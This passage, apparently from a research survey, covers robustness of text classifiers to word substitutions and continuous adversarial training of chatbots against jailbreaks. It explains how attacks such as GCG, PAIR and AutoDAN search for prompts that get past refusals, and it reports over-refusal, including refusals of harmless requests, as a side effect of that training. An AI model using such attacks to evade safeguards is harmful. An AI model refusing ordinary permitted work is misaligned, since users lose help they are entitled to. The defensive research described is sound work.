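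Interval arithmetic is fast because it ignores how the numbers depend on each other, but this also makes its bounds loose. In the three-word example, suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂, subtracts x₁ − x₂ if that difference is positive, and then subtracts 1. The words score 1, 4 and 1, and the true minimum over the whole box is also 1. Interval arithmetic finds that the sum lies between 2 and 6 and the subtracted term between 0 and 2. It combines the smallest sum with the largest subtraction and gets a lower bound of −1. No point in the box produces that combination, so the proof fails because of the arithmetic, not because of a non-word. The looseness accumulates over many layers.

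To reduce the looseness, the researchers trained the network to produce tight intervals. They minimised a weighted mixture of the ordinary error and the worst-case error computed from the intervals, and gradually enlarged the boxes during training. They also added a layer that transforms each word's vector before the program draws the box, which lets the network arrange the allowed replacements so that a box fits them closely. When they removed this layer or drew the box before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on development data.

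The next table compares a convolutional network on IMDB with an attention model on SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate. The "attack" column gives accuracy under the genetic word search described earlier. The "certified" column gives the share of texts for which the program proved the label correct for every combination of replacements.

| Training | IMDB, attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, attack | SNLI, certified |
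|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| With random replacements added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

True robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the IMDB network trained with interval bounds, the two are less than a point apart, even though a median review has 10³¹ possible versions. For the SNLI model trained with random replacements, they are 69 points apart. That model resists the attack almost as well as the one trained with intervals, but the program can prove almost nothing about it. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a loose proof, a weak model or both.

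The guarantee reduces accuracy on unaltered text, from 89 to 81 per cent for the IMDB network and from 83 to 79 per cent for a simpler SNLI model. But checking is fast. The program produced certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

Avoiding these problems by giving every group of interchangeable words the same vector would merge words with opposite meanings. The researchers calculated that chains of neighbours would put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

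In 2019, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues independently developed a similar interval method that also covers changes to characters. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, class the convex hull method of Dong and colleagues as an empirical defence, because its purpose is to find damaging points during training, not to prove that none exist. It therefore has no certified accuracy to compare with those in the table. Hulls fit more tightly than boxes, but Casadio and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding to calculate precisely in high dimensions.

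### Random replacement without a region

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random word substitutions instead of regions in embedding space to turn any classifier into a "smoothed" one. Given a review, the method replaces every word with one chosen at random from a list of related words and runs the original classifier on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. Every input to the classifier is text, so the method involves no off-vocabulary vectors. It also needs no access to the network's internal workings.

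The proof rests on the overlap between lists. If an attacker replaces "good" with "nice", the smoothed classifier draws from the list for "nice" instead. When the two lists share 90 per cent of their words, at least 90 per cent of the draws could have come from either. For a whole text, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

q = 1 − (product of the overlaps of the words replaced)

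where each overlap is the smallest between a word's list and that of any of its synonyms. The prediction is safe if the leading label is ahead by more than 2q. Suppose "positive" has 75 per cent of the votes and "negative" 25, a lead of 0.5. If two words have overlaps of 0.9 and all others have complete overlap, then q = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the lead exceeds 0.38. With three such words, 2q is 0.54 and the proof fails.

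Lists can overlap completely because of how Ye and colleagues build them. They link each word to its synonyms, their synonyms and so on, and take up to 100 words from this chain. If the chain has 100 words or fewer, they all have the same list, and swapping one for another doesn't change the smoothed classifier's output. This resembles merging interchangeable words, but the 100-word limit keeps the enormous group that contains both "good" and "bad" from becoming one list. With lists of up to 1,000 words, accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 88.1 to 67.5 per cent. With lists of up to 20, accuracy was 88.5 per cent, but certified accuracy was 65.6 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for lists of up to 100.

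On IMDB with a convolutional network, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 81.2 per cent. Ye and colleagues also reran the two interval methods on their own synonym sets and obtained 79.7 and 78.7 per cent. On Amazon reviews, the three figures were 24.9, 14.0 and 12.4 per cent. The interval method that reached 79.7 per cent in the rerun had reached 74.2 per cent in its original study, which used different substitution sets, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without its word lists.

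Because SAFER treats the classifier as a black box, it also works with BERT, for which it certified 87.35 per cent of IMDB reviews. The guarantee is statistical because the program estimates the votes from a sample, 5,000 random versions per text according to Casadio and colleagues, with a small allowed chance, such as 1 per cent, of certifying a text wrongly. It applies only to the smoothed classifier and only to replacements in the synonym table.

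The choice of table can make a large difference. Nguyen and Luu attacked a BERT classifier defended with SAFER, using attacks that choose words from their own lists and may change up to a tenth of an IMDB review. Accuracy fell from 92.3 per cent to 39.1 under TextFooler and 30.7 under an attack that takes its suggestions from BERT. These results don't contradict the 87.35 per cent, because the attacks could use words that the proof didn't cover. Human checks of such attacks suggest that many of those words may be poor synonyms, so the lower figures probably overstate the danger somewhat.

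### A radius counted in words

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, kept the idea of a safe radius but measured it by the number of changed words. A text has a radius of 2 if replacing one or two of its words with others from their substitution sets never leads to a wrong label. This unit doesn't depend on the scale or dimension of the embedding, and the radius covers only texts that somebody could type.

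For a small radius, a computer can simply test every possibility. If each of n words has v substitutes, the number of texts with exactly r changes is

C(n, r) · vʳ

where C(n, r) counts the ways to choose r positions. An average IMDB review in this study has 215 words, and the researchers allowed up to five substitutes per word. That gives at most 1,075 texts with one change, about 575,000 with two and 204 million with three. The test is exact, because it ends either with a text that fools the classifier or with a complete list of texts that don't.

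Certification is slow. For BERT on IMDB, certifying a review took an average of 3 seconds for one changed word, 4 minutes for two and 1.8 hours for three, and the researchers didn't attempt four. They certified 87.34 per cent of a sample of reviews against any one change, 74.09 per cent against any two and 61.52 per cent against any three. Short texts are much less stable. On SNLI, where the sentences that could be changed average eight words, only 28.57 per cent of cases survived every one-word replacement and 7.63 per cent survived every three-word replacement.

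| Guarantee on IMDB | Classifier | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of allowed words, by interval bounds | Convolutional network | 74.2% |
| Any combination of allowed words, by SAFER | Convolutional network | 81.2% |
| Any combination of allowed words, by SAFER | BERT | 87.35% |
| Any one allowed word, by enumeration | BERT | 87.34% |
| Any three allowed words, by enumeration | BERT | 61.52% |

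The two BERT figures near 87 per cent mean very different things. SAFER's figure covers changes to every word at once, while Yang and colleagues' covers a change to one word. The two studies also used different word lists and classifiers. Yang and colleagues tested BERT as it was, whereas Ye and colleagues, in SAFER, trained it on randomly altered texts and averaged its answers over thousands of such texts.

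Another measurement by Yang and colleagues suggests why averaging helps. They randomly changed up to a quarter of the words in each text and estimated the share of the resulting texts that BERT still labelled correctly. With 5,000 samples per text, the estimate has at least a 99.5 per cent chance of being within 2.5 percentage points of the true share. For 90.66 per cent of IMDB reviews, BERT labelled more than nine in ten of the random versions correctly. Yet a deliberate search under the same limit fooled it on 89.9 per cent of reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. Combinations of changes that fool BERT exist for most reviews but are rare, so correct labels usually outnumber wrong ones in a vote among random versions.

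### Larger models

Certificates become harder to obtain as networks grow. Casadio and colleagues list verification methods published up to 2023 and the approximate size of the models they were applied to. Methods that give deterministic guarantees over vector regions had scaled to transformers with about a million parameters. Interval bounds, the fastest of these methods, typically become too loose to prove anything useful beyond about ten layers, and the standard version of BERT has twelve. Methods based on random sampling, like SAFER, had scaled to about 100 million parameters, and in one case about a billion.

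Sampling scales better because the proof uses only the model's outputs and doesn't require tracing the calculation through each layer. However, it takes thousands of outputs for each text. Enumeration also works with a model of any size, but each additional changed word multiplies the number of texts to test.

Large language models are hard to certify for reasons beyond their size. The datasets in Casadio and colleagues' survey are mostly classification tasks, where "the same prediction" means the same label. A chatbot can express one answer in many ways, so a certificate for it needs a rule for deciding which outputs count as equivalent or safe. If an attacker rewrites a request from scratch, the new request also falls outside every region described here, whether the region is defined by a ball, a box or a number of words.

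## Whether training on perturbed vectors protects text classifiers

A classifier without a certificate may still be hard to fool, and adversarial training is the usual way to achieve this. When the training perturbs embeddings instead of words, almost none of the altered inputs match a text. This training could still reduce errors on ordinary text, increase resistance to perturbed vectors, or increase resistance to replaced words. Researchers have rarely measured all three effects in one experiment, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in another.

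### How the training works

Miyato and colleagues joined the embeddings of a whole review into one long vector s. At each training step, their program computes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label y and moves s against it:

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The perturbation r has length ε and points in the direction in which the correct label loses probability fastest. The program then adds the error on the perturbed review to the ordinary error and averages the sum over the training reviews:

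loss = −log p(y | s) − log p(y | s + r)

Suppose the classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.80 for a positive review, and 0.70 after the perturbation. The two loss terms are then 0.22 and 0.36, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower both.

A variant called virtual adversarial training replaces the second term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the perturbation. In the example, the divergence between (0.80, 0.20) and (0.70, 0.30) is about 0.026. The program searches for the perturbation that increases this divergence most. At s itself the two predictions are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. The program therefore first adds a small random vector to s and computes the gradient there. Because the divergence compares two of the model's own predictions, it needs no labels, so Miyato and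 colleagues could also train on IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

A model could lower either loss without becoming more stable, simply by learning longer embeddings, which make a step of fixed length ε relatively smaller. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising each embedding v:

v̄ = (v − mean) / √variance

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" normalizes each embedding coordinate by its mean and variance over the whole vocabulary, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts. This fixes the scale of the embeddings, so the model can't reduce the loss by making them larger relative to the perturbation and has to change its behaviour instead.

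### Fewer errors on ordinary text

On the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, virtual adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39 to 5.91 per cent, or about 370 fewer mistakes. Adversarial training with labels cut it to 6.21 per cent. Normalisation doesn't explain the gain, since the baseline's error rate was slightly lower without it, at 7.33 per cent.

The researchers also replaced the calculated perturbations with random ones. With labelled reviews only, random noise reduced the error to 7.20 per cent, a small part of the improvement from adversarial training. When they added the unlabelled reviews, noise reduced it to 6.78 per cent, about two-fifths of the improvement from virtual adversarial training. The direction of the perturbation accounts for the rest. An average review has 239 words with 256 coordinates each, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.004 with the gradient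 and hardly raises the loss.

Training a classifier to be more stable can make it less accurate. On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film-review sentences with few labelled examples, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9 to 19.1 per cent. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on nearly eight million unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on the labelled ones, so training put stability ahead of accuracy.

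All these figures are for unaltered text. The researchers didn't test whether replacing words could fool their classifiers. They proposed the method as a regulariser, which discourages a classifier from fitting accidental details of its training data, rather than as a defence.

### Perturbations that point at words

If the trouble is that perturbations match no word, one remedy is to aim them at words. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, did this by building each word's perturbation from directions to other words. For a word with embedding w, the direction to word k is

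dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖

and the perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

r = Σₖ αₖ dₖ

The program uses the gradient g to set each weight αₖ roughly in proportion to g · dₖ, the rate at which the error rises in the direction of word k. To save computation, it includes only the ten nearest words, so the perturbation of a word vector with 256 coordinates is confined to at most ten dimensions.

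The perturbed vector still usually matches no word. In the earlier two-number example, "good" is at (0.50, 0.20), "nice" at (0.58, 0.26) and "fine" at (0.55, 0.10). If the gradient is (1, 0) and the weight vector has length 0.05, the formula gives weights of about 0.044 for "nice" and 0.024 for "fine". Together they move "good" to (0.546, 0.204), which lies between the two words and matches neither. Even with all the weight on one direction, the vector would match that word only if the step were exactly as long as the distance to it. Weights can also be negative, which moves the vector away from a word.

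Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to reduce accuracy slightly, but on IMDB the error was 6.08 per cent with it and 6.12 per cent without it, a difference of ten reviews out of 25,000. Their baseline had an error of 7.05 per cent. On Rotten Tomatoes the restriction helped more, lowering the error from 15.84 to 14.24 per cent. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia articles by category, the restricted method did slightly worse than no adversarial training, with an error of 0.99 per cent against 0.94.

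They also tried perturbing each word towards only the single best neighbour, which is closer to an actual replacement. This gave an IMDB error of 6.64 per cent, an improvement less than half as large as the one from the weighted sum. Mixtures that match no word therefore seem more useful than steps towards one word for accuracy on ordinary text.

The restriction does make the perturbations easier to interpret. For each perturbed word, the researchers looked up the word its perturbation pointed to most strongly. Restricted perturbations pointed from "better" to "worse" and, in a text by a learner of English, from "practise" to "play". The unrestricted perturbation of "practise" pointed most nearly to "UNFORTUNETELY". The "better" example is also a problem, because the model is trained to keep the label "positive" while the word moves towards "worse". That is harmless for a short step, but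 would be wrong if the step reached "worse".

Sato and colleagues replaced the most strongly perturbed word in a text with the word its perturbation pointed toward, which produced some real texts that the model misclassified. In one negative review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made the prediction positive. They give examples but no success rate, and they did not measure whether their training made such replacements less effective.

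### Resistance to perturbed vectors

Miyato and colleagues tracked the error on test reviews perturbed at a radius of 5.0. The error stayed low throughout virtual adversarial training, but a classifier given ordinary adversarial training eventually overfitted, becoming better at resisting perturbations of its training reviews but not of new ones.

A later method, *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), searches for damaging vectors more thoroughly. It starts from a small random perturbation and takes several gradient steps, pulling the perturbation back whenever it leaves the ball. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for images. In standard PGD training, the model learns only from the final perturbation. FreeLB instead averages the parameter gradients from every point along the way, then updates the model once. The extra gradients add almost no computation,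 because updating the perturbation already requires most of the same calculations.

FreeLB, too, was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text. It raised a BERT model's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Adversarial training tends to make image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures, and Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10 or 15 per cent. The gaps between words in embedding space may explain why text is different, since a small ball around a word's vector seldom contains another word that needs a different label, but the researchers didn't test this.

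One test measured resistance to perturbed vectors by the largest rise in error that a 2,000-step search could find near each text. On CoLA, where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 with ordinary training and 0.00014 with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training. With standard PGD adversarial training it was 0.0128, about twenty times as high as with ordinary training. Training on perturbed vectors therefore doesn't reliably improve resistance even to perturbed vectors.

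FreeLB reduced the rise by about three-quarters, but the rise was already small. A rise of 0.00061 would lower a probability of 0.99 to about 0.9894. The researchers used only texts that every model labelled correctly and chose radii at which a reference model made no mistakes, so these balls were too small to show how the models would behave after a large step.

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-space attacker "strictly stronger" than one who changes text, because it can make changes that are impossible with words. This is true if both attackers must keep the embeddings within the same distance of the originals. But replacing a word usually moves its embedding much further, though in fewer possible directions, so each attacker can make changes that the other can't.

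### Resistance to replaced words

One of the experiments testing Miyato and colleagues' training against discrete replacements uses DNA instead of language. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, trained an LSTM to recognise stretches of mouse DNA that code for proteins. In these stretches, groups of three letters, drawn from A, G, T and C, stand for the building blocks of a protein, and different groups can stand for the same block. An attacker can therefore replace a group with an equivalent one without changing the protein, so human readers don't have to judge whether the meaning has survived.

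Before the model was trained on perturbed vectors, the attack reduced its accuracy from 94.6 to 8.9 per cent. Afterwards, accuracy was 94.7 per cent on unaltered sequences and 33.9 per cent under attack. Training on vectors that matched no symbol therefore partly protected the model against replaced symbols, but the attack still caused errors on almost two-thirds of the sequences the model had labelled correctly. It is uncertain how much of this applies to language, because DNA has four letters, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens with very uneven frequencies.

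Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They trained BERT classifiers with eleven defences and attacked 1,000 test texts with each of several word-replacement attacks. Every attack could change up to 30 per cent of the words in an AG News article or 10 per cent in an IMDB review, and choose from at most 50 candidates per word. The table gives accuracy without an attack, under TextFooler, and under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions.

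| Training | News, no attack | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Altered texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD on vectors | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
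| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |

FreeLB++, the researchers' own variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on the perturbation's length, so the number and size of the steps determine how long the perturbation can get.

Every form of training on perturbed vectors in the table made word replacement less effective. Whether it did better than training on altered texts depends on the data and the radius. On news articles under TextFooler, altered texts gave 38.6 per cent and ordinary FreeLB 31.6. On IMDB, FreeLB was ahead by about ten points, and altered texts barely helped against BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues point out that the number of possible replacements grows exponentially with text length, so altered texts added to training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. IMDB reviews in their data average 208 words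 and news articles 44, which is consistent with altered texts doing worse against FreeLB on IMDB.

Training on altered texts also requires knowing the attack in advance, because the defender has to run an attack to produce them. SAFER has a similar weakness, since it needs a list of synonyms. Li and colleagues gave the defender and attacker different lists, because a defender can't control which words an attacker uses. When both had the same list, SAFER's accuracy on news under TextFooler rose from 31.8 to 46.6 per cent, and two methods that train on convex hulls of synonyms improved by 11 and 16 points. A norm ball doesn't use a synonym list, so it can't be built around the wrong one, but it also contains no information about which words are synonyms.

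Accuracy on unaltered text predicts these gains poorly. InfoBERT, another method that trains on perturbed vectors, matched FreeLB++ on unaltered news at 95.1 per cent, but its accuracy under TextFooler was only 31.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for FreeLB++. FreeLB++ was most accurate on unaltered text with 5 training steps, but its accuracy under attack was highest with 30.

Some apparent resistance comes from the way a defence reports its answers. SAFER's 31.8 per cent accuracy under attack is for a version that averages the scores from many randomly altered copies of a text. Accuracy rose to 78.6 per cent when SAFER instead used voting, choosing the label predicted for the most copies. The votes were often nearly unanimous, so the attacker could no longer tell which replacements were gradually bringing it closer to changing the answer. Li and colleagues believe that voting can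 greatly improve a defence, but they recommend averaged scores for comparisons because the literature offered no effective way to attack defences that use voting.

A classifier can also score higher under attack by ignoring differences in meaning, such as the one between "good" and "bad". Human reviewers found that many of TextFooler's replacements change the meaning, yet the benchmark counts the original label as correct even when a replacement has made it wrong. The slightly higher accuracy of FreeLB++ on unaltered text suggests that it has not become insensitive in general, but measuring how much of its gain under attack is genuine would require human labels for the attacked texts.

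The ranking of defences also depends on the model. Nguyen and Luu tested SAFER and two forms of convex-hull training, but not FreeLB or Miyato and colleagues' method. When they used the TextFooler attack on BERT with IMDB data, SAFER kept 39.1 per cent accuracy and the better hull method kept 23.0. With XLNet, another pretrained language model, SAFER kept only 16.7 per cent and the hull method kept 33.2.

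Nguyen and Luu's own defence leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. It replaces the vector that summarises a whole text with a similar one from a generator trained on natural texts, much as rounding replaces a perturbed vector with a word. With BERT on IMDB, it reached 44.2 per cent accuracy under TextFooler. They found that successful attacks move the summary vector away from those of natural texts, whereas random synonym replacements barely move it. Text made entirely of real words can therefore still produce unusual vectors deeper inside the network.

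Undefended BERT kept 2.3 per cent accuracy in this test and 10.3 per cent in Li and colleagues' test, although both followed the same stated limits, so small differences between the studies mean little. The studies date from 2021 and 2022 and are now useful mainly for understanding how the training works, rather than for ranking defences.

### How stability can reach beyond the ball

Smoothness is the usual explanation for why training on vectors near a word should help with replacements that lie far away. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct label is 2 points ahead, and the lead can shrink by at most 1 point per unit of distance. Replacing a word with another 3 units away could reduce the lead by 3 points and change the predicted label. If training halves this maximum rate everywhere, the same replacement reduces the lead by at most 1.5 points, so the label doesn't change.

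But training only tests the model inside the ball. If the radius is 0.3 and the slope is halved only inside it, a word 3 units away can still cause a loss of up to 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 2.7 = 2.85 points, almost as much as before. Small balls protect against distant words only if the model also becomes smoother outside them. Replacing several words also increases the possible loss. Even if the slope is halved everywhere, two replacements of 3 units each move the text 3√2, or about 4.2, units, and the possible loss of 2.1 points is again enough to change the label.

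Li and colleagues helped to test this by varying the radius. On news articles attacked with TextFooler, PGD training at a radius of 0.01 gave 21.8 per cent accuracy, little better than the 19.1 per cent of an undefended model. Accuracy rose to 43.6 per cent at a radius of 0.1 and 45.2 per cent at 1. According to Luisto's survey, the typical distance between two tokens in the base version of BERT is about 1.5. If the classifier here is similar, a perturbation of 0.1 covers a fifteenth of that distance even when it falls entirely on one word. Few if any replacement words can have been within that radius, yet accuracy under attack was more than double that of the undefended model, so training must have made the model more stable well beyond the radius it used.

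One plausible reason is that the same weights process every text, so making a network less sensitive around many thousands of training texts probably makes it less sensitive between them as well. Training also moves the word embeddings. In Miyato and colleagues' experiment, the cosine distance from "great" to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.244 to 0.159, while the distance from "good" to "bad" grew from 0.361 to about 0.46. For embeddings of equal length L, the straight-line distance from "great" to its neighbour falls from 0.70L to 0.56L, and the distance from "good" to "bad" rises from 0.85L to 0.96L. A model's output can then change little near "good" and still be different for "bad".

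Smoothness doesn't explain all the results. When Li and colleagues widened FreeLB's radius from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5 to 36.1 and then 45.8 per cent, but accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 43.6 to 40.0 per cent before recovering to 42.5. BERT-Attack chooses words that fit the sentence, which may not be close to the original in meaning or in embedding space, so a wider radius may still miss them. But distance alone can't account for these differences, because PGD training improved against BERT-Attack as its radius grew, and FreeLB++ did better against it than FreeLB on IMDB. Li and colleagues also found that adding steps eventually lowers accuracy with and without an attack, perhaps because the perturbed examples no longer resemble the originals.

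Training on vectors in small balls around each word may not fix another weakness, described by Kuleshov and colleagues. In a finite set of reviews, a neutral word such as "definitely" may by chance appear more often in positive ones, so the classifier learns to count it as praise. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" in a negative review to push the prediction towards "positive". A large vocabulary will contain many such words. If "definitely" lies far outside the ball around "certainly", training on perturbed vectors does not teach the classifier to count the two words equally. Training on a negative review with the words swapped does so directly.

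## Whether training on perturbed vectors protects large language models

The classifiers in these experiments had to keep the same label when words changed. A chatbot should refuse harmful requests however an attacker phrases them, and still answer harmless ones. Training it to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its refusals, requires prompts that work against the current model. Finding these in text is so slow that some researchers have gone back to perturbing embeddings.

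### The cost of searching in text

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make a harmful answer more likely. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to pick promising swaps, but it must then run the model on many candidate strings. R2D2, an adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, runs GCG during training.

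*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model for each adversarial example. The paper's own attack on the embeddings needs 10 of each, or about 128 times fewer passes in total. On one A100 processor, one model update takes 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack. R2D2 processes 256 examples per update and the embedding attack processes 64, so the embedding attack is about 122 times faster per example.

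### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues built two training methods on this attack, CAT and CAPO. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". In ten gradient steps, the program looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

maximise over δ the value of log p(ŷ | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

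CAT then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely at the perturbed prompt:

minimise over θ the average of [ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ] − the average of log p(answer | harmless prompt)

Suppose the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the refusal 0.2 (these figures are invented, and whole answers have far lower probabilities). The bracket is then 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.8, it falls to −4.38. The bracket has no lowest value because the harmful answer's probability can always move closer to zero. The researchers therefore add cut-offs to prevent over-optimisation. The last term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

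CAPO doesn't need the ordinary conversations. It compares the model with p₀, the original model before training:

h = log [ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log [ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

If β is 0.25, the target for h is 2. The loss is then lowest when the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is e², or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting further. The original model always receives the unperturbed prompt, because perturbing its input as well made training unstable.

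The radius ε is between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average embedding length, depending on the model. If tokens in these models lie as far apart as in those Jia and colleagues measured, nearly every perturbed prompt would round back to the original request, and CAT would train on almost no new harmful text. It would be surprising if such training protected a model from attackers who add or rewrite whole sentences.

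### Results against text attacks

Training on perturbed vectors protects large language models to a considerable extent. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests. They used three attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. CAT made all five models more resistant on average. PAIR succeeded against Zephyr-7B 40 per cent of the time after R2D2 and 10 per cent after CAT. After CAT, PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

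After CAPO, none of the three attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini. The test used only 40 requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Training Gemma-2B with CAPO but without the perturbations made it no more resistant, so the gain comes from the perturbations, not the extra training.

They also found that models that scored better against the embedding attack scored better against GCG (a correlation of 0.99), and they suggest embedding attacks as a way to evaluate robustness that takes little compute. The evidence for this is weak. By the standard test for a correlation, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all variants of Gemma-2B, and the comparison doesn't include attacks that rewrite the request.

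In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models with continuous adversarial training (CAT) and attacked each with 100 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates before and after training. The win rate shows how a judge model rated each model's answers to ordinary requests against those of an older model, with 50 per cent meaning equal quality.

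| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | Win rate, before | Win rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 64.4% | 7.8% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 41.8% | 5.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
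| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Both attacks became less effective on every model, but the models also became less useful, and Mistral-7B lost most of its quality. Some of the protection may be over-refusal, because a model that refuses many harmless requests would have a low win rate and would also resist attacks, even if it couldn't distinguish them from ordinary use.

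Standard benchmarks can miss this damage. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tests are usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, although a model may refuse far more often with it. They also noticed that R2D2 and their own models tended to refuse commands but accept the same requests, harmful or harmless, when phrased politely, as in "Could you please ...?".

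The benefit also depends on how vulnerable the model was before training. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained CAT from its public code and averaged success rates over four kinds of attack. The average fell from 85.6 to 7.5 per cent for Zephyr-7B and from 85.0 to 10.0 per cent for Mistral-7B. It barely changed for Llama-2-7B, from 11.3 to 10.6 per cent, and rose slightly for Llama-3-8B, from 5.0 to 6.3 per cent. Runs of the same method can also differ considerably. GCG succeeded against 22.5 per cent of requests on the retrained Llama-3-8B, but only 2.5 per cent on a version that was already public.

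### A theory of the transfer

For classifiers, the usual explanation is that training makes the model smoother well beyond the ball. Fu and Wang looked for a proof that something similar can happen in a language model. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its prompt. Their prompts contain N examples of a linear rule, each a vector x with a number y, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict.

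The model first multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W. Training perturbs the resulting embeddings by up to ε. At test time the attacker can't touch the embeddings, but may move the last M examples by up to ρ each before the multiplication, much as GCG alters the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's average error under this attack:

error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

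The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks inputs along different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so increasing it lowers the bound for the same matrix. Moving an input by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value, so an attack on the inputs is also a perturbation of the embeddings.

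Real language models differ greatly from this setting. The proof assumes a single layer of linear attention, Gaussian inputs, a particular starting point for training, and an embedding with no more dimensions than the input. Fu and Wang also simplify the training problem by minimizing an upper bound on the real loss.

The modelled attacker changes real-valued inputs rather than swapping tokens. This difference would matter less if the inputs were one-hot vectors, because an attacker with ρ = √2 could then make every possible token swap and many other changes. But the theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't apply to one-hot vectors.

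The bound is also a poor guide to how large the effect should be. If all singular values were 1, a radius of 1 would halve the fraction, but a radius of 0.05, as in Fu and Wang's experiments, would lower it by less than a thousandth of a per cent. A real embedding matrix has a different scale, so these figures show only that the size of the gain depends on quantities the theorem does not specify.

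The bound can also fall in an undesirable way, because in Fu and Wang's solution a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero. A model that always predicts zero is like a chatbot that refuses everything, in that no attacker can change its output. Its error is constant, which the O(1) term allows.

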